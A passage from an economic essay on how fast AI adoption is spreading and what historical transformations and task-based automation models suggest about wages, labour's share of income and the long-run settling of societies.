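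In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. So their prediction of slow diffusion applies to AI that still requires organisations to adapt. AI that could redesign a company's billing, training and record-keeping by itself would remove much of what held AT&T back.

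AI adoption already seemed to be levelling off in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that about 11% of American firms, weighted by employment, were using AI to produce goods and services, down a percentage point from shortly before. In another survey, the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. An S-curve fitted to these figures would have had a very low ceiling.

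The share of firms using AI has continued to grow since then. The US Census Bureau changed its question, so its newer figures can't be compared with the 11%, but on the new question the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses this rise. If all firms eventually adopt AI and the logistic curve holds, the 18% and 22% figures imply about 29% in July 2027 and half of all firms around the end of 2029. If adoption instead levels off at 30%, they imply about 26% in July 2027. The July 2027 figures would therefore differ by only three percentage points, even though the long-run outcomes are very different.

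Surveys that count any use of AI give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* surveyed executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reported that 69% of the companies used some form of AI, but the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week. More than 90% of the companies had seen no effect on employment in three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees who answered the same question expected an increase of 0.5%.

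Many small businesses also use AI without relying on it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its own training programme, who are probably more ambitious than the average owner. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of them used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Of the owners using AI, 84% reported no change in their workforce. In a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey covered in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, only 6% of the workers using AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

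McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year before, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Most of these firms may be like the Taftville mill when it put a new motor on its old shafts, using new technology without having reorganized their work around it yet. Or many of the uses they have found may not be worth much. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

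In software, researchers can compare an automated task with the finished product. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases could arise if writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, would then reduce the total time to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of its old value, so releases would rise by about 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56% until AI also sped up the testing, design and decisions that make up the rest of the work.

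Effects on jobs are clearest among young workers. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It is hard to know how much of the gap AI caused, since hiring in several of these occupations, notably software, also slowed for other reasons. If AI is the main cause, companies using it may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, whereas automatic telephone dialling hurt women who already worked as operators and left later entrants with other openings.

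Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right that use is shallow and that organisations are slow to change. These figures make their timescale of decades harder to defend. Seventeen years after the first electric motor was used in a factory, motors supplied about 5% of driving power, while more than a fifth of American firms reported using AI less than four years after ChatGPT came out. The two measures differ, because a firm that uses AI once a fortnight may count the same as one that depends on it. But most offices need no new building or wiring to use AI, so there is little reason to expect it to repeat electrification's schedule.

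### AI research on AI

All of these comparisons rest on the assumption that people improve the technology at a fairly steady rate. If AI systems took over the research that improves them, the speed and ceiling of adoption could both change while adoption was still rising. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But it found no sustained doubling of the pace of development.

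These findings are consistent with each other. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had continued at its old speed, the work overall would have gone 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. By the same reasoning, AI would have to make at least half of the work instantaneous to double the pace. This estimate is rough because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and some research has to wait for experiments to run no matter who leads it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has measured the same thing.

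On this evidence, AI development was still incremental in the summer of 2026, but the period is too short to predict confidently what comes next. A logistic curve fitted to 1% in February and 26% in August passes 90% around February 2027 if the ceiling is 100%, but if the ceiling is 30%, the rise is almost over. Surveys of ordinary firms would give little warning of the faster path, because the acceleration would begin inside a few AI companies, before most other organisations had bought anything new.

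### Complete adoption with unequal use

A technology can reach every country and still be used much more in some than in others. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used (the amount in use relative to the size of the economy). Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival dates, but the gap in intensity widened. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. *How do new technologies diffuse* found a similar difference after adding newer digital and energy technologies.

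*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' adoption levels for a typical technology converge by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. This can be reconciled with Comin and Mestieri's findings, because countries that start late can catch up for decades and still level off lower. The paper also found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once you measure how intensively adopters use them. The share of firms using AI could therefore level off while the amount of work they give it keeps growing.

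Adoption data can show how fast a technology spreads and, late in the process, where a particular use levels off, but not how people will share the gains or who will control the machines. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri attribute about three-quarters of this increase to differences in how technology spread, and find that differences in how intensively countries used technology drove it in the twentieth century. A forecaster in 1900 who knew only when each later invention would reach each country would therefore have missed the main reason incomes diverged.

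## Did societies settle down after earlier technological transformations?

The spread of farming and the rise of industry are two cases in which new tools changed nearly everyone's work. Neither followed an overall plan, so both resemble gradual AI automation. Some features of the resulting societies have lasted for centuries, while others have kept changing.

### Farming

People in southwest Asia began cultivating wild cereals roughly 11,500 years ago. Domesticated crops, which could no longer spread without human sowing, took another thousand years or more to replace the wild ones in their fields. Farming then moved across Europe at about a kilometre a year and reached Britain around 6,000 years ago. People in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea started farming independently.

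The world may have had about 5 million people when farming began and about 200 million two thousand years ago. That is an average growth rate of 0.04% a year, at which a village of 100 would gain one person in a generation. Nobody would have noticed growth that slow, but it would have multiplied the population by forty. If foraging could still have fed only 5 million people, a return to it would have left food for one person in forty. Farming was therefore a trap, in the sense used earlier, for humanity as a whole, although small groups with plenty of land could still go back to foraging. The Cheyenne of North America, for example, gave up most of their farming to hunt bison on horseback.

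Few archaeologists now think that farming made the average early farmer healthier. Skeletons from many early farming communities are shorter than those of earlier foragers and show more signs of anaemia, infection and interrupted growth. Some of this evidence is ambiguous, because a scar on a bone also shows that the person survived an illness long enough for the scar to form. Farming spread anyway, partly because farmers had more children and could feed more people on the same land. This is a case of drift in which selection pushed societies in one direction, for reasons that had little to do with people's wellbeing.

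The first states arose in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, about 6,000 years after cultivation began there. States later emerged independently in several other farming regions, which suggests that farming made them likely. But people in highland New Guinea farmed for about 7,000 years without forming one. One proposed reason is that rulers can tax grain more easily than root crops. Grain ripens all at once and stores well, while people can leave root crops in the ground until they need them.

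So societies' dependence on farming became stable, while their forms of government, religions and borders kept changing. The first farmers could not have predicted either outcome, because they had no experience from which to imagine a state that collected taxes. Any forecasts they made are lost, since the Mesopotamians developed writing only at about the same time as their first states.

### Industrial Britain

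British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. According to figures used in the economic historian Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's workers in 1845. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been seventy-five when it ended. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

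Allen explains both phases by the supply of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. Inventions made capital more valuable, so the profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth century. Owners saved and invested much of their profits, but they took decades to build enough equipment to use the inventions fully. Once they had, wages rose along with productivity. In his model, the profits that increased inequality in the early decades also funded the investment that later raised wages.

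Other historians blame the pause on poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, which made food expensive, and on tariffs on imported grain, which kept it expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause is a much weaker precedent for AI, because another wave of automation need not coincide with a war. Allen considers these factors incidental, since his model reproduces the two phases without them.

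Economists also dispute the size of the pause. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show, which would mean that workers gained the most. Allen finds those estimates unconvincing. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Crafts agrees with Allen that workers' buying power lagged behind output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. These two findings are compatible if the food and housing that workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. An employer could then pay the same share of revenue in wages while workers' living standards stagnated.

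The wage recovery after 1840 was not an end state either. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) divides the past four centuries in Britain and the United States into four phases. Output per worker grew in all of them, but average real wages were flat from 1770 to 1840 and again after the 1970s. The last flat phase fits the United States better than Britain, where pay rose on most measures until 2008. By 1970, American wages had risen with productivity for more than a century, and an economist could have concluded that they always would.

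Politics changed along with wages. After the Reform Act of 1832, only about one in five men in England and Wales could vote. Parliament extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, and by 1928 all adult men and women had it. After decades of protest by workers, factory laws limited hours and child labour. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883, and Britain began paying old-age pensions in 1909. Rich countries now spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, up from very little in 1880. But industrialisation did not produce the same politics everywhere. Germany was one of the most industrial countries in the world when it became a dictatorship in 1933, and the Soviet Union was already a dictatorship when it industrialised.

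Birth rates did not settle where forecasters expected. British women had about five children each in the 1860s and about two in the 1930s. Until about 2000, United Nations forecasters assumed that fertility in most countries would settle near 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant. They chose that number because it was convenient, and knew of no force that would hold fertility there. Fertility then fell below that level in many countries, and is now about 1.4 in Britain and below 1 in South Korea.

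Farm employment in Britain has settled at about 1% of workers, down from 36% in 1801, and can hardly fall further. Manufacturing employed roughly a third of British workers in the middle of the twentieth century but now employs less than a tenth, so even "industrial society" was transitional.

Contemporaries mostly misjudged where these changes were heading. David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx, the most important economists of the period, all expected real wages to stay constant. Ricardo and Malthus thought that any rise in income would make the population grow, which would push wages back down. Marx thought that labour-saving machines would hold down the demand for workers. British wages grew very little until about 1840 but rose strongly for the rest of the century. Alexis de Tocqueville did better in the 1830s, when he argued that social equality was spreading irresistibly through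 the Western world. Judging by the twentieth century, he also seems to have been wise to leave open whether equality would lead to freedom or to despotism.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, probably the best-known attempt to describe where industrial progress would end. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, provided there were no major wars or large population growth. People would then have solved the problem of scarcity and could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

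Income per person is now more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and at least six times in the United States. Keynes predicted this growth correctly, even though the world went on to fight its largest war and its population quadrupled. But a British full-time worker's usual week has fallen only from about 47 hours to about 37. At that average pace, it would reach Keynes's fifteen hours around 2230, and the pace has slowed. In the United States, the standard week has been 40 hours since about 1940.

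Weekly hours understate the increase in leisure, because people now start work later in life and spend many more years in retirement. But far more women do paid work than in 1930, so hours per adult have fallen less than hours per worker. The forecast is still wrong after any plausible adjustment.

Keynes had seen why his prediction of a fifteen-hour week might fail. He distinguished needs that people can fully satisfy from the desire to be better off than others, which may have no limit, but he expected these needs to matter more than that desire. Most people have used higher productivity mainly to buy more, including bigger homes and medical treatments that didn't exist in 1930. Employers also prefer full-time staff, and few workers can choose a fifteen-hour week at the same hourly pay. Predicting incomes correctly therefore did not help Keynes predict how people would live. Inferring a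 society of leisure from full automation involves a similar leap from what an economy can produce to what people will do with it.

### A share that stayed put

Around 1960 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed some regularities of economic growth. One was that wages and profits each took a roughly constant share of national income over long periods. Economists were surprised that the US labour share, mentioned earlier, stayed near 60% for a century, because nobody had set a target for it.

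A number can stay stable because some force restores it or because separate changes happen to cancel out. Robert Solow argued in 1958 that labour's share of income had moved considerably within individual industries, and that the overall share was no steadier than one would expect if those movements were unrelated. His argument gives reason to doubt that anything was holding the overall share at 60%.

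Allen's British figures look more like a pull back towards an earlier state. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, and was back near 60% around 1900. Most of the recovery came from wages, which rose 123% while output per worker rose 90%, enough to raise a 50% share to about 59% (50 × 2.23/1.90). But the other shares did not return to their earlier levels. Capital's share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%, and stayed around that level until the First World War, so labour's recovery seems to have come largely at the expense of landowners. If Crafts is right that labour's share hardly moved, there was little decline to recover from.

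The share has since fallen in some countries. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated in 2014 that labour's share of corporate income worldwide had dropped by about five percentage points since 1975. Later work by Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, which treated housing and self-employment more consistently across countries, found a clear decline in the United States but little in most of Europe. Economists disagree about how much of the American decline is due to automation rather than other possible causes, such as large firms' market power and competition from imports. A century of stability was therefore decent evidence about the next decade but didn't guarantee that the share would stay stable, and Kaldor's regularity described economies in which almost every machine needed someone to work with it.

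### The plough and women's work

A technology's effects may last after people stop using it. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that ploughs had shaped the roles of men and women. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after children. She thought that in societies that used ploughs, men therefore came to dominate fieldwork, and that these societies came to see the home as women's natural place.

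Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They matched records of whether more than 1,100 ethnic groups used the plough before industrialisation to a map of the world's languages, then estimated how many of each country's present inhabitants descend from plough users. They then compared countries, controlling for income, climate, livestock and earlier political and economic development.

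In 2000, women's labour force participation was about 12 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in otherwise similar countries where nobody's ancestors had. A typical difference in ancestral plough use between countries (one standard deviation) corresponded to a gap of 5.85 points, compared with an average participation rate of 51%. In countries with more ancestral plough use, fewer firms had women among their owners, and women held fewer seats in parliament. Ancestral plough use can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used ploughs.

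Societies that already confined women to the home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues compared places by which crops their land suited. Ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for millet and sorghum. Where the land suited wheat, barley and rye, people were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants have less equal gender roles today. Alesina and colleagues also compared children of immigrants in the United States and Europe who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour market. Women whose families came from plough-using cultures were less likely to work, which suggests that parents pass on beliefs about women's roles.

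Morgan Kelly objected to the statistics behind this and many similar studies. Neighbouring countries tend to be alike, so 165 countries provide much less independent evidence than 165 unrelated cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) simulated 200 towns scattered over a square, with two unrelated characteristics that each tended to be similar in nearby towns. When that similarity faded out over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the tests found a statistically significant link between the two characteristics, when only about 5% should have. Kelly then examined 27 published studies of historical persistence and judged about a quarter of the results robust. Kelly's follow-up, *Understanding Persistence*, found that basic checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

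The most thorough version is *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), which rechecked a leading result from each of 30 studies. Only two remained significant at the usual 5% level. For the plough, the original analysis put the probability of a link this strong arising by chance at less than 0.1%. This rose to 4.5% after a simple adjustment for world region and distance from the equator. With a more flexible adjustment for geographical trends, it rose to 18% or 28%, depending on the method used to calculate the margin of error.

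Conley and Kelly take these figures to mean that country data can't distinguish the plough's effect from other differences between regions. They stress that the plough may still have had an effect. They didn't recheck the results on immigrants' children, but the same problem could arise there because the parents' home countries are also clustered on the map. Replying to the earlier criticism in *Persistence* (2020), the economist Hans-Joachim Voth questioned whether it was valid but accepted that misattribution and selective reporting are common. He concluded that persistence is real and wanted researchers to find out when it breaks down.

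Later work has supported the statistical warning. *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (Müller and Watson, 2024) found that strong similarity between neighbours produces false positives even after common corrections. Voth has since co-written a guide to handling the problem, *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2025). The plough's influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looked in 2013.

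Even at its original size, the plough effect would not have fixed women's place in society. In the United States, women's labour force participation rose from about a third in 1950 to about 60% in 2000, an increase roughly twice the full plough effect. An old technology could leave lasting differences between countries while participation changed greatly in all of them. If AI has a similar effect, how a country first adopts it might still matter centuries later without determining what life there is like.

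### What carries over to AI

Kelly's objection to counting neighbours as independent cases applies to the history of technology as a whole. More than a hundred countries have industrialised to some degree, but nearly all copied machines, laws and ideas from countries that industrialised earlier, so industrialisation is effectively a single case. Farming began independently in perhaps ten places, which makes its general pattern more reliable, but those societies had no engines, mass schooling or modern states.

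Two cases are weak evidence that society adapts. If each transformation had a 50% chance of causing permanent and catastrophic damage, there would still be a one in four chance that both avoided it. The evidence is weaker still because people can only look back on transformations that left survivors.

Survivorship bias also affects the account of each case, because a society can seem to have adjusted well when the people who did badly are missing from the data. Ancient DNA shows that the farmers who reached Britain 6,000 years ago came from continental Europe and almost entirely replaced the foragers living there. "Britain adopted farming" is therefore hardly true of the island's earlier inhabitants. Similarly, a history of industrialisation based on British wages omits Indian weavers who lost their markets to British mills.

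The biggest difference is that people remained necessary in every earlier transformation. Landowners needed peasants, so when plague killed a large part of England's population in the fourteenth century, the survivors could demand higher wages. Industrial employers needed workers. Governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, which may be one reason they became more responsive to ordinary people.

Allen's explanation of the recovery in wages depends on this need for workers. A mill owner who invested his profits in a second mill had to find people to run it, so investment eventually made workers scarce and raised their pay. If the second mill had run itself, he could have kept investing without hiring anyone. There is no historical example of an economy in which most new capital could run without workers.

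## What do economic models of gradual automation converge to?

There is no historical precedent for an economy in which most machines need no workers, so economists use models to study what would happen. In most recent models, production consists of many tasks, such as planting seed, checking an invoice or calming a patient, and machines gradually take over more of them. The outcomes range from wages rising forever to labour's share of income falling to zero. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether machines will ever be able to do every task and how fast people accumulate machines.

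### Tasks that depend on one another

Doubling a restaurant's ovens doesn't double the meals it serves if its waiters can't take more orders. Cooking and taking orders are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. In the task model, output requires a very large number of complementary tasks. People can do all of them, and capital, which here includes software, can do a share b of them.

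Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyse a model of this type. With the overall productivity constant set to 1, their formula for output becomes

Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. Output is the harmonic mean of these amounts, a kind of average that stays close to the smallest of them. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This number measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and any value below 1 makes the tasks complements. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, which works out at (Y(1 − b)/L)².

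With 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labour, automation has these effects:

| Share of tasks machines can do (b) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 0.91 or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises the wage at first because machines make the output of automated tasks plentiful, which leaves human work as the bottleneck. But it also leaves workers with fewer tasks, and this effect eventually outweighs the first. The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks. By 90%, it has fallen by three-quarters, although output has risen by half. Because wages rise for most of this process, their earlier trend gives little reason to expect the fall.

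Once b exceeds K/(K + L), here about 0.91, there isn't enough useful work for everyone in the remaining human tasks. Some people go back to tasks that machines can also do, where they earn only what a machine earns. Competition then pulls all other wages down to the same level.

More capital can reverse the fall. If machines can do only 90% of tasks but capital grows from 10 to 100, the wage rises from 1.2 to about 30 and the labour share from 11% to about 55%. This happens because output is now limited by the last tenth of tasks, which only people can do. With unlimited capital, the labour share would approach 100%. But if machines could do every task, the wage would stay at 1 however much capital there was, and with 100 units of capital the labour share would be about 1%.

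The recovery also requires owners to keep investing as their returns fall. In the example, the return on a unit of capital drops from 0.98 to 0.25.

### New work for people

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) makes the best-known argument that automation could continue forever without pushing people out of work. In its model, researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones that people initially do better than machines. For example, people might do 40 of the 100 tasks in an economy. If each year companies automate two of the tasks people do, inventors add two new human tasks, and two obsolete machine tasks disappear, people will still do 40 tasks a century later, though hardly any of the original ones.

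Prices help keep the two kinds of invention, automation and new uses for people, in balance. Automation makes labour cheaper, so further automation saves less money and new uses for people become more profitable. This can hold the labour share steady while output keeps growing, which would explain why the US share stayed near 60% for so long.

The balance between automation and new tasks breaks down if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. Companies then automate every task, including the new ones, because inventing work for people is unprofitable when a machine can do it more cheaply from the start. In a plain-language brief on the same model, Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that new tasks won't necessarily appear as fast as automation removes old ones.

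Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs involve any new basic operations. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what output is needed, drafts a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of this long before generative AI. If AI could do each basic operation, it could also do any new job that combines them. This objection is strong for an economy with AGI, but it matters much less before then, because companies can build new jobs around whatever operations AI still does badly.

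### A race between automation and saving

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they mostly interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do the task. In their model, the complexity machines can handle rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines eventually reach it and all tasks are automated. If there is no maximum, or if society insists on human judges and priests, some tasks always remain for people.

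"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66%. Under "business as usual", the share of tasks that still need people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero. Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they did in rich countries over the past century. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before then, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

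In the remaining scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse here too, but they start to recover around the ninth year, because by then people have accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again. During the first few years, a worker could hardly tell this temporary collapse from a permanent one.

Even with a permanent supply of human tasks, wages stay good only if capital grows faster than that supply shrinks. With the parameters of these simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of human tasks shrinks faster than that, wages fall to the level of machine earnings and the labour share goes to zero. If it shrinks by between 9% and 18% a year, wages keep growing and the labour share approaches 100%. Below 9%, wages keep growing and the labour share settles at a constant between zero and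 100%. The economy settles in each case, but predicting where requires knowing the rate of automation decades ahead.

These thresholds are high because they rely on capital growing by 18% a year, which requires people to save 56% of output, far more than rich countries save today. In the simulations, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and a tenth of the capital stock wears out each year, so if people saved 25% of output, capital would grow by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.5% a year. Any rate of automation above 2.5% would eventually bring wages down to machine earnings.

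Scarce land or minerals would make the outlook worse for workers. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply whose owners receive 10% of all income. Even under business as usual, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the level of machine earnings after 25. Because the resource is scarce, each additional machine is less productive, so machine owners eventually stop adding more. Output, capital and wages approach fixed levels, whereas in the other simulations output grows forever.

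Society could also deliberately limit automation. Korinek and Suh find that if enough jobs stay reserved for people, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Slowing automation can also bring workers large gains, but the economy loses a growing fraction of its potential output.

A high labour share would not guarantee that most people earn well. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" can earn ever higher wages while automation devalues everyone else's work. The workers displaced by earlier automation may not be able to do the tasks that remain.

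### How tightly the remaining tasks bind

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a task model to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They emphasise "weak links", meaning that total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task because tasks are complements. Their elasticity of 0.3 makes this constraint even tighter than in the worked example.

Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, with everything else unchanged. Output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. If AI did cognitive work worth a third of GDP infinitely well, output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and by less than 20% with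 σ at 0.3. These figures leave out the later effects of automating more tasks, which Jones and Tonetti consider the main source of growth. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of subsequent productivity growth would not have happened.

In the model, the long-run outcome depends on how far automation goes. If people must always do some tasks, the machines' output becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls to zero, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes. If the share of human tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays at about 37% and growth gradually accelerates.

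When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth in these three cases is indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Even in 2060, income per person is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In this model, nobody could tell from growth figures within a working lifetime which of three very different outcomes society is heading for.

A second version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result mainly shows where the model stops being usable. Long before then, the economy would run into limits on energy, land and materials like those in Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource.

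The forecasts also depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks companies had automated in each period. On their main estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. This uncertainty could change the paper's conclusions about timing, and the paper is still preliminary.

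Other forecasters accept much of this reasoning but expect automation to come sooner, and Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks large gains can come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that harm may come earlier, since someone could do great damage by using AI to break a single vital link, such as the financial system.

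### Models with more than one outcome

In the task models above, a given set of assumptions leads to one long-run outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025), the same assumptions can lead to more than one. In this model, workers need time to find jobs, and employers need time to fill them. AI learns from the people who use it at work. As it improves, it makes them more productive but also gives their employers more opportunities to replace them.

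In Wang and Wong's model, AI capability grows at the rate µH − δ, where H is the fraction of people in work, µ is how fast AI learns from them, and δ is how fast errors erode what it has learned. Capability stops changing when H = δ/µ. Wang and Wong assume that AI would lose half its capability in 18 months without new learning, which makes δ about 0.46 a year. If µ were 0.6, for example, employment would settle at 0.46/0.6, or about 77%. If more people were in work, AI would improve and replace some of them, and if fewer were, it would deteriorate and jobs would return. Employment can overshoot in both directions before settling, much as populations of foxes and rabbits do.

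The model has two other possible outcomes. AI may never take off, which leaves an ordinary labour market. Or it may improve without limit and make workers so productive that employers keep hiring them. Employment then ends up slightly higher than before, but wages make up a smaller share of income.

Under Wang and Wong's main estimates for the United States, only the outcome with limited AI is possible. Productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23%, with about half of the loss in the first five years. Limited and unlimited AI are both possible only if replacing a worker is moderately expensive or employers have strong bargaining power. Under still other assumptions, infinitely many paths lead to the outcome with limited AI, and the starting conditions don't determine which one the economy follows. Because the 23% loss and the unpredictability depend on different assumptions,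 combining them into one forecast would be a mistake.

The version that the Richmond Fed published in 2026 has the same 23% loss but reverses one result about the transition. In the earlier version, allowing for changes in how easily people find jobs made employment fall more sharply. In the later one, Wang and Wong report that it makes employment fall more slowly. The timing of the losses is evidently less certain than their eventual size.

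This model's tendency to restore employment after a fall also depends on AI needing employed people to learn from. If AI could maintain its skills by practising on its own or learning from other AI systems, a fall in employment would no longer weaken it, and nothing in the capability equation would make employment recover.

### Automating the first rung of a career

Junior work also trains the people who later do senior work. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which young people choose between a job that requires no experience and a career that starts with junior tasks and leads to better-paid senior ones.

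Suppose juniors earn 40 and seniors earn 60, and machines then become able to do junior tasks for 10% less. In the model, the junior wage falls to 36 and the senior wage rises to about 64.4. Lifetime earnings rise from 100 to 100.4, but more of the money arrives late. If interest totals 50% between the two halves of a career, the value of the career to someone starting out falls from 40 + 60/1.5 = 80 to 36 + 64.4/1.5 ≈ 78.9. Some young people therefore choose the other job, and the economy later has fewer experienced workers.

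When automation saves only a little money, this loss outweighs the gain and long-run output falls. When it saves a lot, output rises. The economy settles into a steady state in both cases, and for almost any set of parameters the model has only one. Incremental automation can therefore lead predictably to a poorer society, even though every company that automates cuts its costs. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would make some workers worse off, because people who are already senior receive the higher senior wage without having had the lower junior one.

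Asriyan and colleagues tested the theory on industrial robots in the United States. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of workers rose more, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. They estimate that robots raised output overall, but that people leaving the labour force cancelled almost all of the growth in GDP. The employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI fits the same pattern, but it isn't yet good evidence for the theory, because the damage would appear only when those who missed out on junior jobs would have become senior.

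How fast companies automate can matter even if it doesn't change where the economy ends up. Asriyan and colleagues contrast their model with one by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in which companies automate too fast because workers can't easily borrow money or change occupation. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the harm is temporary and output eventually rises to a higher level, but slower adoption would protect workers during the transition. In Asriyan and colleagues' model of junior jobs, the gains come first and the losses persist, so a smooth start would be a misleading guide to the long run.

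### Does ownership freeze or drift?

Korinek and Suh's main model has a single representative household that receives both wages and capital income. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because it owns the machines. In a real society, incomes would depend on who owned the machines, as in the earlier example of two societies with identical machines. According to Wang and Wong's summary of a survey by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, AI that allowed capital to reproduce itself would similarly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income.

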